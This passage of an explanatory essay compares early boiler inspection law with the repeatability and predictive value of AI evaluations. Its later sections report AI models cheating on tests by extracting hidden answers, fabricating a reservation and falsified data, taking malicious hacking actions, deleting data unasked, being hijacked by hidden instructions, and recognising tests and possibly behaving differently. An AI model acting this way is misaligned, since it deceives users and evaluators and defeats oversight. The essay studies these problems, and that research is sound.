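The commission held public hearings in the autumn of 1916, and the orders took effect on 1 January 1917. Cook says the hearings led to few changes. The final orders kept the exemption for insured boilers, the state certificate, the forms, the 21-day limit and the duty to report cancelled insurance. One change raised the exemption limit for small low-pressure boilers from 8 horsepower to 12.

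The fate of the draft's strictest proposal is less clear. It would have barred any newly installed boiler without the Code stamp unless the commission and another certified inspector examined it together, and even then it would have applied the higher factor of safety of 6. Cook does not list this rule among those that lasted. His table for 1921 gives California's factor as 5 for new boilers under ASME's rules and 5.5 for second-hand boilers with lap seams.

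California is still stricter with unstamped boilers if the state learned of them late. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Maximum Allowable Working Pressure of Existing Installations* requires a safety factor of at least 5 for a power boiler not built to the Code if an inspector had reported it by the end of 1935. For a lap-seamed boiler that nobody had reported by then, it requires at least 8. If the calculated bursting pressure is 400 psi, the first boiler may run at up to 80 psi and the second at up to 50 psi.

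The insurers' duties have also lasted, with some additions. The California Code of Regulations' *Boilers Exempt from Inspection by Qualified Safety Engineers Employed by the Division* gives insurers 21 days to report a refusal or cancellation. When company, city or county inspectors examine a boiler, the report must now list the repairs they ordered, and they must notify the state when the repairs are finished. The state may also inspect any of these boilers itself, so it can check an inspector's work without first showing that something is wrong.

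### One boiler's chain of records

Suppose a builder in Ohio makes the example boiler and sells it to a laundry in California in 1917. The first record is the steel mill's stamp on the plate. The Code required the builder to lay out his plates so that, after cutting, at least one of these stamps stayed visible on the finished boiler. Without a stamp, the boiler could not have been matched to the breaking tests of its steel.

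After completing the boiler and testing it with water at 168 psi, the builder stamped it with ASME's symbol. He added a second stamp with a serial number and his name in characters at least a quarter of an inch high. The Code's pattern for this stamp also had a space for a state's name, followed by "STD", so the Code's writers evidently expected states to adopt it.

The Code also fixed the stamp's place for each type of boiler, so that an inspector who had never seen the maker's drawings would know where to look. On a horizontal boiler with return tubes, a common factory type, the stamp went on the front head above the middle rows of tubes. The Code did not allow insulation to cover it.

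ASME's stamping rules did not require an outside inspector to witness any of this. The symbol meant that the boiler met the Code in every detail, but the builder applied it to his own work. California therefore required a certified inspector to examine each new boiler before installation and add his own stamp.

The laundry then had to give the boiler a permanent number and report its location to the commission every January. At the first inspection, if the inspector could not otherwise determine the size and spacing of the rivets, the owner had to remove enough of any covering for him to do so. With these measurements and the strength stamped on the plate, the inspector could repeat the builder's calculation and get 112.75 psi. He then filed his report and issued the certificate, which the laundry had to post under glass in the engine or boiler room.

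| Record | Who vouches for it | What a stranger can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Plate stamp | Steel mill | Strips from the plate met the 55,000 psi minimum |
| ASME symbol and serial number | Builder | The builder claims to have followed the Code |
| Stamp before installation | Certified inspector | Someone other than the builder examined the new boiler |
| Annual report | Certified inspector | What he found on the day of his visit |
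| Posted certificate | The same inspector | The boiler may run at up to 112 psi for a year |

A second inspector could repeat the measurements and arithmetic behind some of these statements, but for the breaking tests and the drilling of the rivet holes he depended on the names stamped in the metal. Even a fireman who knew none of this could read the limit, 112, from the certificate on the wall and check the gauge against it.

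### Old boilers and different limits

California's changes to the Code concerned only existing boilers, and other states also treated these boilers in their own way. In Cook's table for 1921, every American jurisdiction requires a factor of 5 for new boilers, including Massachusetts, which still had its own rules. The factors for old lap-seamed boilers differ. If such a boiler is more than twenty years old and has a calculated bursting pressure of 400 psi, they give these limits:

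| Where the boiler is | Factor of safety | Highest pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri or Wisconsin | 4.5 | 89 psi |
| California, New Jersey or New York | 5.5 | 73 psi |
| Massachusetts or Detroit | 6 | 67 psi |

The gap was wider if the owner sold the boiler to a buyer in another state. For a second-hand boiler with a lap seam, Massachusetts and Detroit required a safety factor of 8, which would allow only 50 psi, while California's factor of 5.5 would allow 73 psi. Although a builder could now sell one new design in many places, a dealer in old boilers still had to know where each one would be used.

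New York applied its rules to existing boilers first. The New York State Industrial Commission's *Rules for the construction, installation, inspection and maintenance of steam boilers* (1917) set July 1917 as the effective date for one group of paragraphs and January 1918 for the rest. The paragraph numbers in the first group match those in the Code's part on existing boilers, so builders seem to have had an extra six months before the construction rules applied to them.

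### One inspector for several states

The American Uniform Boiler Law Society, which Gorton chaired, campaigned for states to adopt the Code. It is hard to tell how many laws resulted from the campaign, because states had their own reasons to want uniform rules.

States that adopted the same code did not have to trust each other's inspectors. If California doubted that Ohio examined its inspectors properly, it could insist on sending its own inspector to the builder's shop.

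In June 1919 Carl Myers, Ohio's chief boiler inspector, called for an organisation that could set the same qualifications for inspectors everywhere. He and six other chief inspectors founded the National Board on 2 December. ASME's chronology dates the founding to February, four months before Myers proposed it, so the Board's own date is more likely to be right. According to the National Board's *Our First 100 Years*, the December meeting was held to form a committee with full power to write examination requirements for all the states to use.

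Cook lists eight states, six cities and one county as members in 1919. The states included California, Ohio and Pennsylvania, but not New York or Massachusetts. The members took part because they already enforced boiler laws, and the Board could not impose a boiler law on a state that had none.

ASME gave the Board a seat on the Boiler Code Committee before the Board's first general meeting, held in Detroit in February 1921. Myers took the seat, so state officials, who had conferred with the committee since 1916, now had a member on it. In 1921 Myers gave the Board's aims as "one code, one inspector, and one stamp", and the Board issued its first commission, a certificate that an inspector could use in more than one state.

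The Board also let manufacturers register their boilers and file a data report on each. In later versions of the report, the builder describes the materials and design, and both the builder and the inspector sign. A state official can find the report using the boiler's National Board number, so the record no longer depends on the owner keeping the paperwork.

Registration was cheap, with the original fees in Brennan ranging from 25 cents for the smallest boilers to $3 for those above 500 horsepower. Ten square feet of heating surface counted as one horsepower, so a boiler with 1,000 square feet was rated at 100 horsepower and would have cost $1 to register. By 1924 the Board had authorised 75 manufacturers to register boilers, and 338 inspectors held its commissions.

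States accepted these commissions in different ways. From 1925 California required inspectors to score at least 75 per cent on the Board's examination. The California Department of Industrial Relations may now excuse a commissioned inspector from its own written examination. The inspector must still show in an interview that he knows the state's orders, and must have worked as an inspector within the past eighteen months.

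Maryland relied more on outsiders. Under its 1939 code, the state accepted an insurer's inspector if he held a certificate from the National Board or from another state with a substantially equal examination. The state did not pay him, and the owners of the boilers he inspected paid no state inspection fee. His commission lasted only while he worked for an authorised insurer and kept up the state's standards.

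A shared examination gave an official in Maryland good reason to think that an inspector from Ohio knew what to look for, but not that he had been careful in a particular inspection. For that, the official still depended on the insurer's supervision, the chance of a second inspection and the threat of the inspector losing his commission.

### How many states adopted the Code

Cook's table for 1921 shows seven states and the city of Detroit applying ASME's rules to new boilers. The true number was higher, because the table omits Maryland. A 1920 act in the *Laws of Maryland* required a new Board of Boiler Rules to base its construction rules on the Code, and barred inspectors from passing any new boiler that fell short of the board's rules.

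By 1982, 46 states had adopted the Code, according to the United States Supreme Court. ASME now puts the number at 49, along with every Canadian province. Alabama did not pass its boiler law until 2000, according to the National Board, and put its rules into effect in 2004. South Carolina's 2005 law ended what Tanner, in *South Carolina's Boiler Law*, calls a 30-year endeavour, in which 27 legislators had introduced bills.

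ASME's count includes states that have adopted only some of the Code's sections. The National Board's *Tabulation of ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Codes* shows that Alabama requires the sections on power boilers and materials but not those on nuclear components. The gap in adoption was larger for unfired pressure vessels, such as storage tanks. In November 2009 the chairman of the federal Chemical Safety Board was still urging more states to adopt ASME's rules for them (Snow, 2009, *CSB chairman wants more states to adopt ASME pressure vessel code*).

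### What happened when ASME's answer was wrong

Once so many states relied on the Code, an answer from ASME could decide whether a product sold. In the Hydrolevel case, the answer concerned the delay in the company's fuel cutoff. The delay prevented splashing water from switching the burner on and off. The Code for heating boilers required a cutoff to act when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the water glass.

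A cutoff with a delay could still meet the rule if an installer mounted it higher, so that the delay ran out while water still showed in the glass. But the question sent to ASME in 1971 was whether a delayed cutoff could operate after the water had dropped below the glass, which was bound to get an unfavourable answer. ASME's reply warned that a delay gave no positive assurance against a dangerous water level. It went out on the society's letterhead, signed by an employee, which made it look like the judgment of a neutral body.

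Hydrolevel learned of the letter from a customer and complained in 1972. ASME then wrote that the Code did not prohibit delays, provided the fuel was cut off before the water dropped below the visible part of the glass. That was closer to the rule's meaning, but Hydrolevel continued to lose sales, and it sued in 1975. Its competitor's parent company and Hartford Steam Boiler settled, while ASME went to trial and lost.

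In the Supreme Court, ASME argued that it should not be liable for volunteers who had abused their positions without its approval to profit someone else. Six of the nine justices disagreed, reasoning that the letter had done harm because it carried ASME's authority, and that the society was best placed to stop its own people from misusing it. The three dissenters thought it unfair to make a non-profit society pay under antitrust law for acts it had neither authorised nor gained from.

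The majority's point about prevention is persuasive. A customer who received the letter could not tell who had drafted it, and a state inspector would have had good reason to follow it. But ASME knew where its committee members worked and could have asked someone without a stake in the product to review the letter.

In 1978, while the lawsuit was still going on, ASME began publishing its boiler committee's interpretations. It later raised the minimum number of people who had to review an interpretation from two to five. It also told people who received an answer that anyone harmed by it could appeal. Publication probably helped most, because a competitor could see a damaging answer when it appeared instead of hearing about it from a lost customer. Adding reviewers offers less protection if they all come from the trade.

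## Whether two testers of an AI model get the same result

States could accept each other's boiler inspections partly because a second inspector, using a checked test gauge and the same rules, would have read nearly the same pressure. An AI evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do, also produces a number. Several teams have tested the same models, or tested one model in more than one way, and their results give some evidence of how closely those numbers agree.

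### What goes into a score

The models discussed here read and write text, and many can also operate other software. To evaluate one, a tester chooses the exact version of the model, a set of tasks, a harness, the number of attempts at each task and a scoring rule. The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions, runs tools for it, controls how much of its earlier work stays in its input, and stops it when it reaches a limit.

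Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* sets out these choices for a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The model may reason at length and run Python programs for up to 30 seconds each. It may use up to 1,000,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, but once it has used 660,000 it must submit an answer in its next message. A correct answer scores one point, and a wrong or missing answer scores zero. The instructions also list the versions of the mathematical software available to the model.

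The tasks and the scoring rule are like a pressure gauge, because they turn the model's behaviour into a number. The harness, the software that runs the model on the tasks, is more like the siphon, pipe and cock that connect a gauge to the boiler, since a fault there can spoil the reading of a good gauge. The instructions, limits and number of attempts correspond to the prescribed procedure. The closest equivalent to a test gauge is a second marking of the same answers, as when a person re-marks a sample that a program has marked.

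Inspectors could trace a test gauge back to a set of physical weights, but few AI tests have a comparable reference standard. One exception is a mathematical proof written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Two testers who check the same proof in Lean will get the same verdict, but someone still has to translate the problem into Lean correctly. Epoch AI had an AI model translate 18 of the 68 problems in one collection, and warns that errors may remain.

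### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished. The score compares the model's play with this baseline, so wasted moves lower it.

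In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two sets of scores for one OpenAI model, one from each of two test harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to carry the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense the history when it grows long. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

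| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%. A tester using only the Standard harness would have concluded that the reasoning setting matters a great deal, while one using only the other harness would have concluded that it hardly matters.

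OpenAI had already found a likely reason for the difference in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

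OpenAI recommends that testers use these settings because its own products use them. It benefits from higher scores, but testers do learn little about a product that keeps a model's memory from a test that removes it. ARC Prize also has a good reason to use its Standard harness, because it puts every developer's models under the same conditions.

Engineers could convert boiler trials to standard conditions because they knew how much heat the feed water needed. Nobody has a formula for converting an AI model's score from one harness to another. Changing the harness multiplied Sol's score by about 2.9 and Astra's by 1.6, which left Astra's almost at the maximum.

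ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels the harness, but scores are easily quoted without those labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, Standard. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement over Sol.

### Three ways to count cheating

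METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled person would take to do it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same harness. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task prohibits. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

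| How METR treated cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for counting cheating can change the result. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that would take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if the tester counts cheating as failure, 50 per cent if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 70 per cent if the tester counts cheating as success. On these tasks alone, the model's time horizon would be below 16 hours under the first rule, exactly 16 hours under the second and above 16 hours under the third.

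Two testers could therefore agree on everything Sol did and still report figures that differ more than twentyfold. Their figures would be much closer if both used METR's usual rule and recognised the same attempts as cheating. METR says that the harness's instructions and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, and it did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts left no data for several of the informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval around 71 hours.

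### Errors in the tests themselves

Two testers can get the same wrong number if the test contains mistakes, just as two inspectors would if their gauges had the same misprinted dial.

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI dropped one widely used coding test and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro. The public version of that test has 731 tasks drawn from changes that programmers made to real software. A model must write code that passes tests for the new feature without breaking anything else. The leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

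OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro in July. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two reviews of them. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgment, marking 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the whole set. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task, and this method found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445.

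The faults could lower or raise a score. Some tests required details missing from the instructions, and some instructions were misleading, so good code could fail. Other tests checked too little, so incomplete code could pass.

The pass rate of 80.3% implies that models were passing many of the broken tasks. A model that solved every sound task and no others would score 72.6% if 27.4% of the tasks were broken, or 65.9% by the engineers' count. At least 8 to 14 points of the best score, depending on the review, therefore came from tasks considered broken. Weak tests may account for some of these points and copying for others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

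FrontierMath had a similar problem, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted its questions. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42 per cent of the original 350 in total. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the correction raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. The uncorrected test was therefore better for comparing models than for judging how much mathematics any one of them could do.

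Epoch keeps most problems in its FrontierMath benchmark private so that models cannot learn the answers in advance. It has published only twelve, so an outside tester who doubts a score can't rerun the whole test. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to a subset of the problems that other developers cannot access.

### Tests run by several governments

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes, has run joint tests since 2024. Its *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot, which the American, British and Singaporean institutes led. The Korea AI Safety Institute lists the need to align methods among its lessons. A second exercise tested two models in ten languages and had problems with imperfect translations and subjective scoring.

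The third exercise examined which settings affect test results. In its cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the European Union ran two models on 40 hard hacking puzzles and 79 easier ones, with ten attempts at each. They started from a common set-up, then each changed different settings. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, lowered one model's performance but not the other's. The choice of puzzles affected the results more than any of these settings.

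The apparent conflict with the ARC-AGI-3 results comes from a difference in what was removed. Models that lost one programming tool still had another that could do much the same job, but the ARC-AGI-3 harness removed reasoning that the model could not get back.

Chance still made a large difference to individual puzzles. One model solved 39 of the 79 easier puzzles on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 45. A tester who gave each model a single attempt could have reported a pass where another reported a failure. Repeated attempts made the overall success rate less uncertain, though most of that improvement came from the first five.

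### Singapore and Korea test the same three models

Singapore and Korea made a more direct comparison between testers. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 office and personal tasks in which a model handles private information. In one, the model has to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. Its notes include a reminder, which only its own side may see, to consider suing the other company.

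Each institute designed six of the twelve tasks and ran all twelve ten times on each of three models. Both used the same scoring criteria and the same judge, a fourth model. But each built its own harness, with different tools and limits. The fourth model also played the human user, and the institutes connected it to the tested model in different ways.

A run counted as fully successful only if the model did everything correctly and mishandled no information. The percentages of such runs were:

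| Tasks | Model | Singapore's result | Korea's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two results are within 5 percentage points of each other. In the sixth, for Model B on Singapore's tasks, they differ by 23 points. Two identical tests of 60 runs each would usually differ by no more than about 18 points by chance, so the different set-ups probably contributed to this gap.

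Model B handled information safely in nearly all of these runs at both institutes, so the gap came from how well it did the tasks. A ranking by fully correct runs on Singapore's tasks would put Model B first in Singapore's results and last in Korea's. The institutes deliberately kept their different set-ups, so no one can tell from their results which difference caused the gap.

Close results in the table can also hide differences. On Korea's tasks, the two results for Model C are less than a point apart, but Singapore found that the model met 89.7% of the criteria for doing the work correctly, and Korea found 74.2%. In Korea's runs, 19.1% of the safety criteria did not apply because the model had not got far enough to face the risk, compared with 2.5% in Singapore's. Singapore also left out 17 runs on these tasks because they had hit a limit, while none of Korea's runs had.

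The simulated user also caused problems. In one flight-booking run it invented a confirmation number and flight times, which the tested model then treated as real. In about 5 per cent of Singapore's runs, mostly with Model B, the simulated user started behaving like the assistant. Baek and colleagues thought this had little effect on the scores.

### Checking the judge

People re-marked a tenth of the runs at each institute. They agreed with the judge on 405 of 408 criteria (99.3%) in Singapore's sample and 390 of 408 (95.6%) in Korea's. But a run is fully successful only if it meets every criterion, so one disputed mark can change its outcome. In Singapore's sample, the reviewers and the judge agreed on only 91.7% of whole runs.

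Some disputes were about what the criteria meant. In one case, a model had to summarise a list of software problems without revealing secrets, but it read only the problems' titles. The judge marked it safe because it had revealed no secrets. The human reviewer said the criterion did not apply, because the model had never seen the secrets.

Judges did much worse in the third joint exercise, where Seah and colleagues found that two judge models disagreed with people on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. Baek and colleagues had used narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email contained a password, instead of asking for an overall verdict on safety. That probably explains part of why their judges did better, although the models, tasks and languages also differed.

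Re-marking the same answers checks the judge but not the harness, just as checking a pressure gauge in a workshop won't reveal a blocked pipe on the boiler. To check the whole arrangement, someone else has to run the tasks again.

### Standards adopted and still in draft

The governments' network has made this kind of work its main purpose. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network changed its mandate and renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

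So far the institutes have shared software more readily than binding rules. Korea built its harness on Inspect, a testing program from the British institute. For the hard hacking puzzles, the third exercise used a version written by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the American standards agency NIST.

Formal standards do not yet settle how to run a test. ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for managing AI systems, covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities, so two laboratories could both follow it and still use different harnesses and scoring rules. The American center's guidance on automated testing of language models is closer to what testers need, but it is voluntary, and NIST issued it in January 2026 as a draft for public comment.

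### Can testers make their results repeatable soon?

Testers can copy software exactly, which no gauge maker could do with a bent tube. If two laboratories use the same model version, tasks, harness and scoring program, most of the remaining difference in their results is due to chance, which they can reduce by running more attempts. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, has done something close to this. It reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it reproduced OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4 using OpenAI's own agent program. It also recorded its hardware, because hardware can affect coding tests.

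Singapore and Korea provide further support, since most of their overall results were close even though they built their harnesses separately. A shared harness would probably have brought the results even closer.

The main argument against a fixed procedure is that it may not suit the next model. Developers build new ways for their models to remember and use tools, and a harness without them measures something less like the product. If each developer's model has its own harness, testers can repeat a result but can't fairly compare it with a competitor's. New models may also expose unforeseen loopholes in the scoring rules.

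Some models also detect that they are being tested. When the booking site would not open in the flight-booking task, one model inferred that it was in a test environment, made up a reservation and went on to plan the calendar entries. A harness with a slower or less convincing website could produce this behaviour more often, even with identical instructions and scoring.

The report on the Singapore and Korea tests identifies the models only as A, B and C, so a third laboratory could not repeat the comparison from the report alone. The institutes could fix this by naming the models and their versions.

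Repeatable results look achievable now for a well-defined test with a shared harness. Keeping a test useful long enough to become a standard is harder. ASME's committee proposed to consider revisions to its boiler rules at least every two years. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July.

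## Whether AI test results predict behaviour in use

Two laboratories can get the same score from an AI model and still not know how it will behave for its users. A boiler inspector, by contrast, had a formula for the bursting pressure, and the Code limited a new boiler's working pressure to a fifth of that. A boiler that passed inspection was also usually in much the same condition six months later, because a plate took years to corrode through. AI testers have only a rough substitute for the formula and no known safety margin, and developers keep changing the models.

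### Forecasts instead of a formula

Nobody can calculate from a model's internal numbers how often it will deceive a user. OpenAI has instead tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating a model's use before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had the unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of a tool, and the share of bad replies was the forecast. After the release, they ran the same grader on real conversations to check the forecast.

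When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 84 per cent of the time. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Forecasts this accurate are useful for spotting trends, but a fivefold error in a calculated bursting pressure would use up the Code's whole factor of safety.

Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for the model GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. They traced most of the largest errors to differences between the rehearsal and the live service, which engineers may be able to fix. Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that it would misbehave as often as the model before it. The forecasts did better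 than that assumption where rates had changed substantially, but nobody knows beforehand which rates those will be.

Rare failures are harder to predict. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, a rehearsal of 1 million has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one. If the rehearsal finds none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 per million. At that rate, a service with 10 million conversations a day would have about 30 disasters a day.

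### Load and margin

The factor of 5 was meaningful because pressure has a unit and more pressure is always harder on a boiler. A boiler that can hold 168 psi can also hold 112 psi. Few AI tests have a scale like this, where passing at one level implies passing at every lower level.

Repeated attacks are the closest AI equivalent to a boiler pressure test. The testing company Gray Swan tried to hijack OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with malicious instructions hidden in material the model was reading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the developer's report on its tests, gives an estimated 8.5 per cent chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, compared with 27.0 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of attempts is a little like the pressure in a boiler test, since a model that resists 15 has also resisted the first five. But the result is a poor guide to how the model will respond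 to a new kind of attack.

Changing the wording of an AI system's instructions can affect a test result more than repeating the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and an internet connection seemed to be available. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

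OpenAI also tested Astra on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged 34 of them (0.063 per cent) for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 73 for Sol. This evidence is better than the boiler evidence in one way, because it gives a failure rate, whereas the boiler code's safety factor of 5 never corresponded to one. But developers, users and governments have not agreed on how low the rate should be, and nobody knows how much it would rise if users gave the model harder tasks or wider permissions.

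### A fixed model in changing surroundings

A model's file does not corrode as a boiler does, and every copy is identical, but the developer rewrites its standing instructions and connects it to new tools, and users apply it to new tasks. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during a single release than between successive releases, partly because the instructions changed.

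OpenAI published its report on Astra on 3 September 2026. By 29 September it had added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An annual inspection would miss such a change. The closest boiler case is Morewood Lake, where the engineer replaced the safety valve between inspections.

### Whether a test measures what its name claims

A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence of the quality it is supposed to measure. The hydrostatic test was good evidence of whether a boiler leaked, but poor evidence that it had a factor of safety of 5.

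*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined the construct validity of AI benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers at leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16 per cent of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results.

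One of their examples is a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't predict how the model will do with larger numbers.

In the review, two experts independently assessed the same 46 papers and agreed only moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The review also covered published benchmarks, so its percentages may not apply to the private tests that developers now use before a release.

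Developers have run into the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a perfect score on a test of exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had been trained on the test material, in which case the score would partly measure memory. It therefore built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than Sol. The second result is good evidence of a real gain in skill, which the perfect score alone could not provide.

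### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a boiler, an AI model can often tell a test from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness. It may then behave better than usual, or worse if it treats the situation as a game without consequences.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Each developer's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

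These scores also depend on how the researchers measure them. Li and colleagues found that all the models rated real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models as less test-like than those with other models. Using the same questions for every model could lower a score by as much as 0.08.

Williams and colleagues compared ordinary tests with real conversations for a single model, GPT-5.2.

| Sign of evaluation awareness | In tests | In real use |
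|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the model, shown the record, calls it a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's written reasoning mentions a test of its conduct | 1.2–26.8% (conduct tests only) | 0.018% |
| Its written reasoning discusses how people will grade or monitor it | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

Exam-style questions and requests for a file with a standard name often made the tests recognisable as tests. In OpenAI's rehearsals, which start from real conversations, all three figures were within a factor of 2.6 of the figures for real use.

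How much this distorts a result depends on whether the model acts on what it recognises. In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If such a model misbehaves in one real task out of 100 and recognises 99 per cent of tests, the tester will see one failure in 10,000 tests. If it recognises half of them, the tester will see one in 200.

Most models may be far from that case. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1 per cent between apparent tests and apparent use. Another study found that a model's written remarks about being tested had little effect on what it did. But Li and colleagues cite experiments that changed models' safety-related behaviour by strengthening or suppressing their internal signals of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One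 Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

These findings are compatible if most models recognise tests but behave much the same, while a few change their behaviour. This is of limited help to someone deciding about one particular model, which could be in either group.

In 2026, Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But across all of Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how much it reasoned. Apollo had only three days and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), another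 outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

OpenAI had somewhat better evidence from its rehearsal on coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of these tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra did better only because it recognised the tests, but it may have recognised some without writing so in its reasoning.

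### Looking inside the model

If a model's behaviour in a test may be misleading, testers can look for evidence in its internal computation. This approach, called interpretability, is the closest thing AI has to an inspector examining a boiler from the inside with a lamp and hammer. A language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it works. Testers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect patterns in the activations that are associated with deception, for example. They can also add numbers to the activations to push the model towards honesty and see whether its answers change.

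The fairest way to test these tools is to plant a fault and ask someone else to find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one hidden fault each, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. Another AI model, acting as investigator, could chat with the faulty model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about the fault. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

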